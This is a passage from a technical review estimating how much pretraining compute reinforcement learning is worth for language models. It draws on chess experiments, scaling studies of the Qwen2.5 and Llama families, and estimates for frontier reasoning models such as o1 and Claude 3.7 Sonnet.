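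The CEG rises on the right side of the curve (lower losses) because RL is equivalent to a nearly constant cut in pretraining loss, and that cut takes a larger multiple of pretraining compute as the loss approaches its floor of 0.412. Between losses of 0.60 and 0.50, $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL is always equivalent to a cut of 0.08 to 0.09. This is close to the additive-in-score reading, with pretraining loss as the score.

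The figure of 2 million shows where the method fails. The fitted baseline reaches only 24.7% at the floor, so under this fit no amount of pretraining could take a model without RL past that score. After $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL, any base model with a loss below about 0.498 scores above 24.7%, so it has no finite CEG. After $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the loss threshold is about 0.470. Some ceiling on the score without RL is plausible, because a perfect predictor of human games would still make human mistakes. But 24.7% is an extrapolation, and the true ceiling could be quite different.

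Even the finite figures are uncertain. The baseline curve explains only 70% of the variation in scores before RL. If the true baseline were 28% higher than the curve at the point where it matches the stronger model in the example, that model's CEG would be about 8, like the weaker model's, and CEG would no longer rise between the two. Uncertainty about the floor has less effect on the direction of the trend. Moving the floor up or down by its reported margin of 0.009, with the exponents held fixed, gives a CEG of 7.5 to 9.2 for the weaker model and 25 to 55 for the stronger one.

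The baseline may also be too low in general. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning gave lower pass@1 than fine-tuning on the moves alone, and the fine-tuning runs lacked an intended adjustment for longer texts, so some of the apparent gain from RL could be recovery from a weak fine-tuning stage. These CEGs also exclude the compute used for RL, which at $10^{20}$ FLOPs is more than the largest pretraining run in the sweep used.

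A steeper RL slope doesn't by itself show that the compute-equivalent gain is growing. According to the fits, raising RL compute from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs adds 1.8 points to the score at a loss of 0.60 and 3.8 points at 0.50, but the relative improvement falls from 25% to 19%.

The paper doesn't give the pretraining law's two other constants, $A$ and $B$. They cancel out of the ratio for compute-optimal models, but they would be needed to convert the result for a particular model, such as one with 680 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. Researchers could refit them because the trained models are public. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess RL Models* contains 680 checkpoints from 28 models trained with RL, and a companion collection contains the base models.

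### Larger models or longer pretraining

In the chess law, the score after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL depends only on pretraining loss, regardless of whether a developer reached that loss with more parameters or more tokens. But that choice does affect the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose the base model is compute-optimal and the developer wants to match the gain from RL by increasing only model size or only data. With the exponents above, limited model size accounts for 63% of the base model's reducible loss and limited data for the other 37%. This split follows from the condition for an optimal balance between the two, so calculating it doesn't require $A$ or $B$. The next table gives the resulting CEG for the shorter RL run of $10^{18}$ FLOPs.

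| Pretraining loss | Matching with parameters only | Matching with tokens only | Matching with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

The same RL is worth more compute when the alternative is longer pretraining, as it was in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Pretraining on more tokens could never by itself match any of these three models after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL, because the cut in loss equivalent to that RL is larger than all of the loss that comes from limited data.

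Experiments on language models show the same dependence on the baseline more clearly. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models in the table below on general web text and then on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They then fine-tuned these models on 100,000 worked examples and applied RL. The scores are averages over two maths benchmarks, with one answer per problem.

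| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

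RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points in every case, with no clear trend by parameters or tokens. But the same number of points can correspond to very different amounts of pretraining. For the smaller model pretrained on 80 billion tokens, RL added 5.9 points, while quadrupling the general pretraining added 2.0. RL was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 2.8, if the 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining are included. For the larger model pretrained on 80 billion tokens, RL added 4.4 points, while doubling the general pretraining added 10.7. By the same calculation, RL was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2.

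At 80 billion tokens, the CEG was smaller for the larger model, the opposite of the trend among the stronger chess models. The 4-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 20 general tokens per parameter and was still improving quickly with more data, while the 1-billion-parameter model had been trained on 80 and had little left to gain. The comparison therefore reflects how thoroughly each model was pretrained as much as its size.

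The middle row for the smaller model allows two estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from one RL run. Quadrupling the number of parameters at 160 billion tokens added 9.2 points, which makes RL's 4.7 points worth about twice the compute. Doubling the general pretraining instead added only 1.3 points, which makes RL's gain worth about eight times the compute, although that figure extrapolates beyond the longest run. Both are rough conversions from Qi and colleagues' scores, not their own estimates, and a difference of a point or so could be noise.

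Qi and colleagues found that performance improved little beyond 80 to 160 pretraining tokens per parameter, with or without RL. On tasks outside mathematics, some scores fell with more than 160 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for the levelling-off: if pretraining loss determines the score after RL, smaller improvements in loss lead to smaller improvements in that score. Further pretraining would then be an inefficient use of compute, but the CEG of RL would rise, because matching RL would take even more pretraining.

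Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against a growing return from larger models in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They applied RL to base models, without fine-tuning them first, until scores stopped improving. They compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on MATH before and after RL, but RL did not improve its score more than it improved the smaller model's.

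This result fits a constant or falling multiple better than a rising one, but telling constant from falling would require scores from more base models, to show how steep the baseline is at each size. The larger model was also pretrained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, against 50 for the smaller one, which put it below the Chinchilla ratio. The *EvoLM* scores suggest that a 4-billion-parameter model may need longer pretraining before its size makes much difference.

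The evidence is more consistent for longer pretraining at a fixed model size. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Each checkpoint went through its own final stage of pretraining with a falling learning rate, then fine-tuning and RL on about 25,000 problems. As in chess, models with more pretraining reached higher scores at the same RL compute and improved faster. The experiment provides no evidence about model size because only the number of pretraining tokens varied. And since scores before RL also depend on pretraining, faster improvement during RL is again not enough to show a rising CEG.

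These comparisons depend partly on whether each model completed the final stage of pretraining. Qi and colleagues compared models trained for 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. After fine-tuning, pass@16 on the easiest MATH problems was 18.0% for the model with a complete 40-billion-token run and 9.4% for the corresponding checkpoint. A sweep over unfinished checkpoints can therefore make short pretraining look worse than it is. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their mathematics experiments by finishing pretraining separately for each checkpoint, whereas Bansal and colleagues took their checkpoints from the middle of longer runs.

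With RL compute held fixed, a model with ten times the parameters can generate only a tenth as many tokens in its attempts, because each token takes more compute. The chess models' slopes still rose slightly with size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, but the best size for a budget is a different quantity from the compute-equivalent gain.

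### The data and the problems

Adding pretraining text that suits the task has a much larger effect on RL than adding more of the same text. Bansal and colleagues pretrained another 1-billion-parameter model with about 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, mixed into the original 50 billion. This increased pretraining compute by only about 20%, but RL then raised the MATH score by substantially more than it had for either the original model or the 4-billion-parameter one.

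The experiment changed both the amount and the content of the data, so it doesn't show that 20% more general text would have helped. About a fifth of the original mixture was mathematics, so the extra tokens roughly doubled the amount of mathematics. By comparison, the larger model used four times the original compute. A developer who improves the data mixture while also building a larger base could easily attribute the extra benefit from RL to scale.

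Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied continued pretraining on mathematics while keeping the general pretraining fixed. Without the continued pretraining, models sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone. The gain from RL tended to increase with more mathematical text, but it shrank as models were fine-tuned on more worked examples before RL.

Benchmark scores may also fail to show an improvement in the base model until after RL. In *OctoThinker* (2025), checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of additional maths-focused training had similar scores before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it. Any formula that predicted the gain from RL using the earlier scores would therefore be wrong for at least one of the checkpoints.

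RL can help early in pretraining. After only 4 billion pretraining tokens, RL raised the GSM8K score of Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model from about 2% to 18% in successful runs. Some runs with other random seeds failed to improve, even though their training rewards looked almost the same as those of the successful runs, and these failures disappeared only by 10 billion tokens. Averaging over all the early runs would show a smaller gain from RL and a steeper rise in that gain with further pretraining.

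Bansal and colleagues also found that a base model's pass@k predicted its score after RL well. Making many more attempts per problem during RL did not make up for a weak base model. On hard problems, RL with 64 attempts per problem reached about the same final accuracy as RL with five, but used more compute.

Their results may also help explain the flat pass@16 curves in chess. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when they applied RL directly to the base model, but when they first fine-tuned it on the same problems, RL raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning may already have provided much of the improvement in pass@k. If so, the CEG measured by pass@k would depend on whether the baseline is a fine-tuned model, as in the chess calculation, or a base model.

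Problem difficulty also matters. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems that took a known number of operations to solve. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then tried RL on several ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if its intermediate steps were right too.

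On problems from the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided the RL training problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it could almost never solve.

Pretraining also had to include some examples of each setting in which the problems appeared. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how often the model saw simple two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model's skills did not transfer to the new setting after RL. At 1%, they transferred even to problems with 20 operations. A small increase in the right kind of data can therefore turn almost no gain from RL into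 a large one, without any increase in total pretraining.

The experiment did not vary model size, so it can't show whether a larger base would need fewer examples. It does suggest that testing models of different sizes on one fixed set of RL problems could show the gain either growing or shrinking with scale, depending on which model the problems are slightly too hard for.

The best way to split a fixed compute budget after pretraining also depends on how many operations the test problems require. Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided compute between RL and further next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On test problems in that range, pass@1 was highest when RL got 20% of the compute. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving most of the compute to RL worked better.

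## Reinforcement learning on released model families of different sizes

Researchers can study models far larger than those in the controlled experiments by running the same RL on each member of a released model family. But they don't control the pretraining, and most don't report enough to calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

An early example is Tülu 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI applied RL with verifiable rewards in 2024 and 2025 to post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The institute reported a larger improvement on MATH at 405 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes. It measured the improvement in points, so the compute-equivalent gain could have grown or shrunk with model size.

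### A scaling law for the Qwen2.5 family

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared model sizes more systematically, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba released each size as a base model and as an "instruct" model, which it had post-trained. They trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 maths problems, ordered from easiest to hardest, and tested them on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

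Their "test loss" $L$ is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, so it is an error rate and not a pretraining loss. For a model with $N$ parameters and RL compute $C$, they fitted

$$\log L(N, C) = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope $k(N)$ measures how quickly RL reduces the error. It rises with model size towards a limit of $K_{\max}$, reaching half that limit at size $N_0$. $E(N)$ sets the starting level for each size.

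Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the early part of each model's training and got $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion for the base models. When they fitted it using only the models with up to 32 billion parameters, they got 0.152 and 17.4 billion. The second fit implies a slope of 0.122 for the 72-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.114 from the first.

The table applies the first fit to each base model. The error reductions are calculated from the law, while the final scores are measured.

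| Parameters | Slope $k$ | Cut in error from 10x RL compute | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.014 | 3% | 11.6% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% |

If a 7-billion-parameter model gets 70% of the problems wrong partway through RL, ten times more RL compute multiplies its error rate by $10^{-0.047} \approx 0.90$, which brings it down to 63%. If a 72-billion-parameter model gets 50% wrong, the same increase multiplies its error rate by $10^{-0.114} \approx 0.77$, which brings it down to 38%. The larger model's error rate falls more, both in percentage points and proportionally.

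The advantage of size levels off, though. Doubling the model from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters raises the slope by almost half, while doubling it from 72 billion to 144 billion would raise it by only 8%. Even for an infinitely large model, each tenfold increase in RL compute would cut error by no more than 27%.

The evidence for this levelling-off is weaker than the close fit suggests (the law explains over 99% of the variation). Only one model has more than 32 billion parameters, and the formula for $k(N)$ always levels off eventually. The data determine where the curve bends, and both fits put the bend well inside the tested range.

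The choice of problems probably also affects the slopes. Tan and colleagues ranked the problems' difficulty by how often the 7-billion-parameter instruct model solved them. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solved only 7% of the test problems even after RL, so most of its groups of attempts probably contained no successes and gave no training signal. Easier problems might have given the small models steeper slopes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted constants depend on the dataset and don't carry over to other tasks.

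The trend is also limited to maths. RL improved scores on four other maths benchmarks, but changed little in programming and science. On logic puzzles, it made some of the larger models worse, so their compute-equivalent gain was below 1.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted, but the early-training fit gave a lower limit, $K_{\max} = 0.089$, compared with 0.128 for the Qwen2.5 instruct models. By these fits, the two families have almost the same slope at 7 to 8 billion parameters (0.037), but at about 70 billion it is 0.077 for Llama and 0.103 for Qwen. Both slopes rise with model size and then level off, but a forecaster couldn't use one family's rate for the other.

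### What the levelling-off implies for the multiple

Whether the CEG rises with the RL slope depends on the scores before RL. Tan and colleagues don't tabulate those scores, but an alternative formula in their appendix allows a rough estimate. The formula includes a term for the largest reduction in error that RL could achieve at each size. Its fitted values are 7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 19 at 7 billion, 25 at 14 billion, 33 at 32 billion and 31 at 72 billion.

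Subtracting these from the final scores gives approximate scores before RL of 11%, 15%, 20%, 21% and 30%. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter model solves 18.2% of the problems, about as many as an 11-billion model would without RL, which is a multiple of about 4. The 7-billion model solves 33.8%, more than the 72-billion model without RL, so its multiple is above 10. If each run had achieved only 85% of its maximum reduction, the two multiples would be about 2.5 and 10.

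These multiples are ratios of parameters, which equal ratios of pretraining compute only if all the models were pretrained on the same number of tokens. The maximum reductions are also extrapolations from the first 30% of training. Still, the estimate suggests that the CEG rose between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It can't show what happened above 7 billion, because the 14-billion-parameter model with RL beats every model in the family without RL.

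The law gives more information about large models, but it only compares longer RL with shorter RL. From 14 billion to 72 billion parameters, the error after RL fell roughly as $N^{-0.2}$. At that rate, training on ten times as many problems is equivalent to using a model about $10^{k/0.2}$ times larger. With the unrounded exponent of 0.205, this factor is 2.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 4.6.

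If $k$ levels off while the exponent for model size stays the same, the extra multiple from longer RL also levels off. The return to longer RL then grows with size among small models but approaches a constant among very large ones, as in the multiplicative reading, where a given extension of RL is worth the same multiple of compute on every base model. The multiple would start rising again if error fell more slowly with model size beyond this range than it does within it.

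This holds when every model trains on the same number of problems. If RL compute is fixed instead, a model twice as large can train on only about half as many. Larger models don't seem to make up for this by needing fewer problems. In the appendix formula, the number needed for half the maximum reduction ranges from about 3,600 to 5,900, with no clear trend by model size. Near the limit, halving the number of problems would reduce the multiple by more than a third.

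Tan and colleagues found that, at equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model early in training because it could take more training steps. Had they stopped there, they would have concluded that the larger base model made RL less productive.

### Ceilings on what RL can reach

A straight line on Tan and colleagues' logarithmic axes implies that enough RL would eventually remove almost all errors. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran RL for much longer and found that scores level off well before that. They modelled the share of problems solved, $R_C$, as an S-shaped function of RL compute:

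$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the score's ceiling under RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which RL has produced half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the score rises around that point.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the first half of that run, excluding the earliest stretch, predicted a ceiling of 100%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, and the run leveled off near that value.

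They also ran their recipe, ScaleRL, on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token. The test used 1,000 held-out maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last column below is calculated from their fitted values.

| Model | Ceiling $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
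| 8 billion, standard batch | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| 8 billion, larger batch | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
| Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

Scout's ceiling is 6.5 points above that of the better of the two 8-billion-parameter runs, well outside the margin of about 2 points that Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. Scout also overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its RL compute.

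The effect on efficiency is less clear. Scout reached half its gain much sooner than the 8-billion-parameter run with the larger batch, but later than the 8-billion-parameter run with the standard batch. Batch size therefore affected the speed of RL more than the choice of base model did.

The ceilings limit how far RL can substitute for a larger base model. On these curves, no amount of extra RL would bring the 8-billion model up to 71%. Its CEG rises with the length of the run, then levels off. Scout's higher ceiling doesn't mean that RL multiplied its pretraining compute by more, because Scout may also have started higher. Khatri and colleagues' table of fitted values doesn't include the starting scores. There is also no series of models without RL to show how much pretraining would produce the same improvement.

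Two models can't establish a trend with size, and these two also differ in architecture. Khatri and colleagues say a natural next step is a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data together.

### One recipe doesn't suit every size

Khatri and colleagues also found that details of the RL recipe can matter as much as the base model. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52% to 61%, a bigger improvement than switching from the better 8-billion-parameter run to Scout.

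Some of these details matter more for larger models. In the finished recipe, the higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still improved Scout. Another popular training objective, GSPO, sometimes caused performance to collapse midway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. A researcher who developed a recipe on small models and applied it unchanged to large ones could see the gain from RL shrink with scale because of the recipe rather than model size itself.

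The best number of attempts per problem also depends on the base model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed total number of attempts among attempts per problem, problems per batch and updates. It used about 120,000 GPU-hours of RL on three instruct models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. These models are too close in size, and differ too much in other ways, for a comparison by scale.

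As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 512 on problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. It levelled off lower on problems that the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time, because most of the added attempts go to problems that the model still can't solve.

A fixed set of problems is harder for a small model than for a large one. If the pattern holds across model sizes, a long RL run with 8 or 16 attempts per problem would suit the small model better and understate what RL could do for the large one. Penalties that discourage the model from changing too much or becoming too repetitive raise a similar issue. Cheng and colleagues found that these penalties helped on the easier problems but destabilised training on the hard ones.

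Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held total RL compute roughly equal across Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by giving larger models proportionally fewer updates. In one setting, the smallest model got 65 updates and the largest got 14.

They conclude that the best way to allocate a compute budget depends on its size, the model's size, the type of reward and the test. They don't claim a general law, and their data would hardly support one. When they fitted curves relating reward to the share of compute used for updates, a flat line predicted held-out runs better on average than any of the curves. They also used only two attempts per problem, so at most half of the pairs could be expected to contain both a success and a failure. Runs this short mostly measure the early stage of RL, and a larger model that gets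 14 updates has little chance to show that it could eventually perform better.

### Equal starting scores, unequal gains

Converting RL gains to compute can be awkward, as a comparison of two Qwen3 base models shows. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) develops a form of RL that needs no correct answers and compares it with ordinary GRPO, which does. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, mostly in maths.

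| Model | Pass@1 before and after RL | Gain | Pass@16 before and after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 31.3% → 45.6% | 14.3 points | 63.3% → 70.2% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 31.1% → 50.6% | 19.5 points | 66.1% → 74.2% | 8.1 points |

The two models started with almost the same pass@1, so headroom doesn't explain why the larger one gained more. But the similar starting scores make it impossible to calculate a CEG for pass@1, because doubling the number of parameters without RL added almost nothing and the baseline slope is therefore about zero.

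Pass@16 does improve with size before RL, by 2.8 points from the 4-billion to the 8-billion model. If every doubling of parameters added that much, RL's gain would be equivalent to having about 5.5 times as many parameters for the 4-billion model and 7.4 times for the 8-billion model. The apparent rise comes from a difference of 1.2 points between the two gains, which noise could easily produce.

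The larger model's higher pass@16 may explain why it gained more in pass@1. Before RL, it could occasionally solve a few more of the problems, which gave RL more correct solutions to reinforce. The pass@1 scores before RL didn't show this difference.

Size also seems to matter on tasks without a correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model compared pairs of stories against a list of criteria, which grew by one every 100 training steps. A separate model, GPT-5.2, then chose between stories written before and after RL.

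The win rate of trained Qwen3 models against their own starting points rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%, so the choice of family made as much difference as a large increase in size.

Converting a win rate against the starting model to compute requires knowing how often larger models beat it without the added RL. Motwani and colleagues provide such comparisons for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Against the 8-billion-parameter model without added RL, it won 12.1% of comparisons before RL and 40.0% after. Because it still lost more often than it won, RL was worth less than a doubling of parameters, even though the trained model beat its own starting point 73.9% of the time. Without similar comparisons for the other sizes, the rising win rates don't show whether the compute-equivalent gain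 also rose.

The quality of the reward also changed with model size, because each model learned from its own judgements and the 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 4-billion-parameter one at picking the best of its own stories. Bai and colleagues' study of human feedback had a similar problem.

### How members of a family differ besides size

Tan and colleagues say that parameter count is the only variable in their Qwen2.5 comparison because the models share an architecture. Their claim leaves out differences in how the companies trained the models, which could make the return to RL seem to rise or fall with size.

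Companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. Meta made its 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model, then training them partly on the outputs of larger models. These are the two smallest models in Tan and colleagues' Llama test, while the two largest come from the earlier Llama 3.1 release. The Qwen team also used larger models to train the smaller Qwen3 chat models, the kind Motwani and colleagues started from.

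When a family's small models are distilled, they may already have learned some of what RL would otherwise teach them. RL would then add less to them than to the large models, and the gain would appear to grow with size. Distillation also makes it hard to say how much compute went into a small model, because part of its ability comes from compute spent on its teacher.

Meta also pretrained the larger Llama models in that comparison on more data, using about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3.1 models and up to 9 trillion for the smaller Llama 3.2 models. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that the RL slope depended more on tokens than on model size, so some of the apparent effect of size in Llama could come from the data.

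Equal token counts don't make the models equivalent either. The Qwen team reports pretraining Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. If every size was trained on all of them, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had 36,000 tokens per parameter and the 72-billion-parameter model had 250. The smaller model probably had much less to gain from further pretraining, which would raise its CEG, as it did for the smaller model in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

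Scores also don't always rise with model size within a released family. On Tan and colleagues' test, Alibaba's own Qwen3 models scored 41.8% at 4 billion parameters, 36.6% at 8 billion and 41.2% at 32 billion. A baseline drawn through scores like these would be too flat to give a meaningful compute-equivalent gain.

Finally, Qwen's pretraining data may include the test problems. Tan and colleagues held these 500 problems out of RL, but they come from a public collection. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. If they already recall the answers reliably, their scores before RL will be high and RL will seem to add little. If they recall the answers only occasionally, RL could make that recall reliable, and the gain would seem to grow with size. The similar pattern in Llama makes it less likely that something peculiar to Qwen's data produced the whole trend, but the two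 companies could have trained on some of the same public problems.

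## Estimates from frontier reasoning models

Companies release the parameters of the Qwen and Llama models, but they usually don't disclose even the size, training compute or pre-RL scores of frontier models. Outside researchers have estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from benchmark scores and launch charts. Since November 2026 they have also had pretraining losses from OpenAI and Anthropic.

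### Placing a reasoning model on the pretraining curve

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

One study estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by fitting a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to benchmark score against pretraining compute for one company's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The CEG is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by the training compute of the non-reasoning model.

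In the simplest sigmoid, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose that amount is 1.15 and RL raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 75%. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.10, so the CEG is $10^{1.10/1.15}$, or about 9. If the log-odds rose by 0.9 per tenfold increase, the same scores would give a CEG of about 17, and if they rose by 1.4, the CEG would be about 6.

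On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Ho and Berg estimated a CEG of about 9x for o1 at its high reasoning setting. They repeated the calculation for two sets of competition maths problems and for other OpenAI models, including o3. They also made an estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, treating it as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Reasoning training probably increased total training compute by less than 20%, so leaving it out of the CEG makes little difference.

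CEG varies widely by benchmark. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG was four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, a maths test, as on GPQA Diamond. The OpenAI models had a higher CEG on Mock AIME than on the other maths test, MATH level 5, while the Claude models had a lower one. On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

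Ho and Berg call parts of their own method "quite suspicious". Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve includes the gains from both, so it rises too steeply with compute, which makes the CEG estimate too low. Another error could make it too high. The calculation divides by GPT-4o's actual compute, so if GPT-4o scores above the curve, its lead over older models counts as part of the gain from RL.

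The method could not be extended to many other companies. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and the analysis had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek has a further problem because it trained its V3 model partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model, R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of RL before it became the base for the final R1.

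### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

Reasoning models also produce far more text when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg separated the effect of thinking from that of training by dividing the CEG with thinking by the CEG without it. The two effects were roughly equal. Because CEGs multiply, a total of 10x would split into about 3.2x from training and 3.2x from thinking.

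This split probably overstates the contribution of training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking increases its output by another 10 to 20 times. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the two models at equal token counts instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls only slightly below the line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, so most of the improvement comes from chains of thought that are about 30 times longer.

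But the older model could not have improved as much by writing 30 times more, because RL made the long chains useful. Whether their benefit counts as part of the gain from RL depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The gain is small if both models use the same number of tokens, but much larger if each can use as many as improve its results.

Either version of the gain could change with base scale, and the two could change differently. A larger base might make better use of a long chain of thought, which would raise the second version, but it might also solve more problems without one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that models have been getting rapidly better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, apparently not because of RL. If larger bases are part of the reason, some of the ability that long chains used to add would already be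 present before RL.

### Ord's exchange rates

Ord also tried to estimate the pretraining compute equivalent to longer RL runs, starting with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a maths competition, over about a hundredfold increase in compute. More thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord reasons that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

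A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. The approximate scores in the two charts imply increases of about 4,300x and 7,400x, so 10,000x is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Ord converts inference compute into equivalent pretraining compute using two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. Matching that increase in inference takes 1,000,000 times more RL compute, so RL compute would have to grow by that factor to equal a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which was roughly the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4.

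The chain is easier to examine as a formula. Multiplying RL compute by $r$ is worth multiplying thinking by $r^{1/2}$, and multiplying thinking by $m$ is worth multiplying pretraining by $m^{2/3}$. Together,

$$\text{equivalent increase in pretraining compute} = r^{1/3}$$

Ten times more RL is thus worth about 2.2 times more pretraining. This is the multiplicative law with $g = 1/3$, so the best share of the budget for RL is a quarter at every scale. The formula has no term for the base model, so it gives the same 2.2x for ten times more RL on GPT-4o as on a base model a thousand times larger.

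That independence is an assumption. OpenAI's charts come from one short period in which its base models hardly changed, and in the chess and Qwen2.5 experiments, the RL slope rose on stronger bases. The exponent of 1/3 is the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute, divided by the points gained per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the RL slope doubled on a larger base while the return to pretraining stayed the same, the exponent would be 2/3, and 32 times more RL compute would match a tenfold increase in pretraining, instead of 1,000 times.

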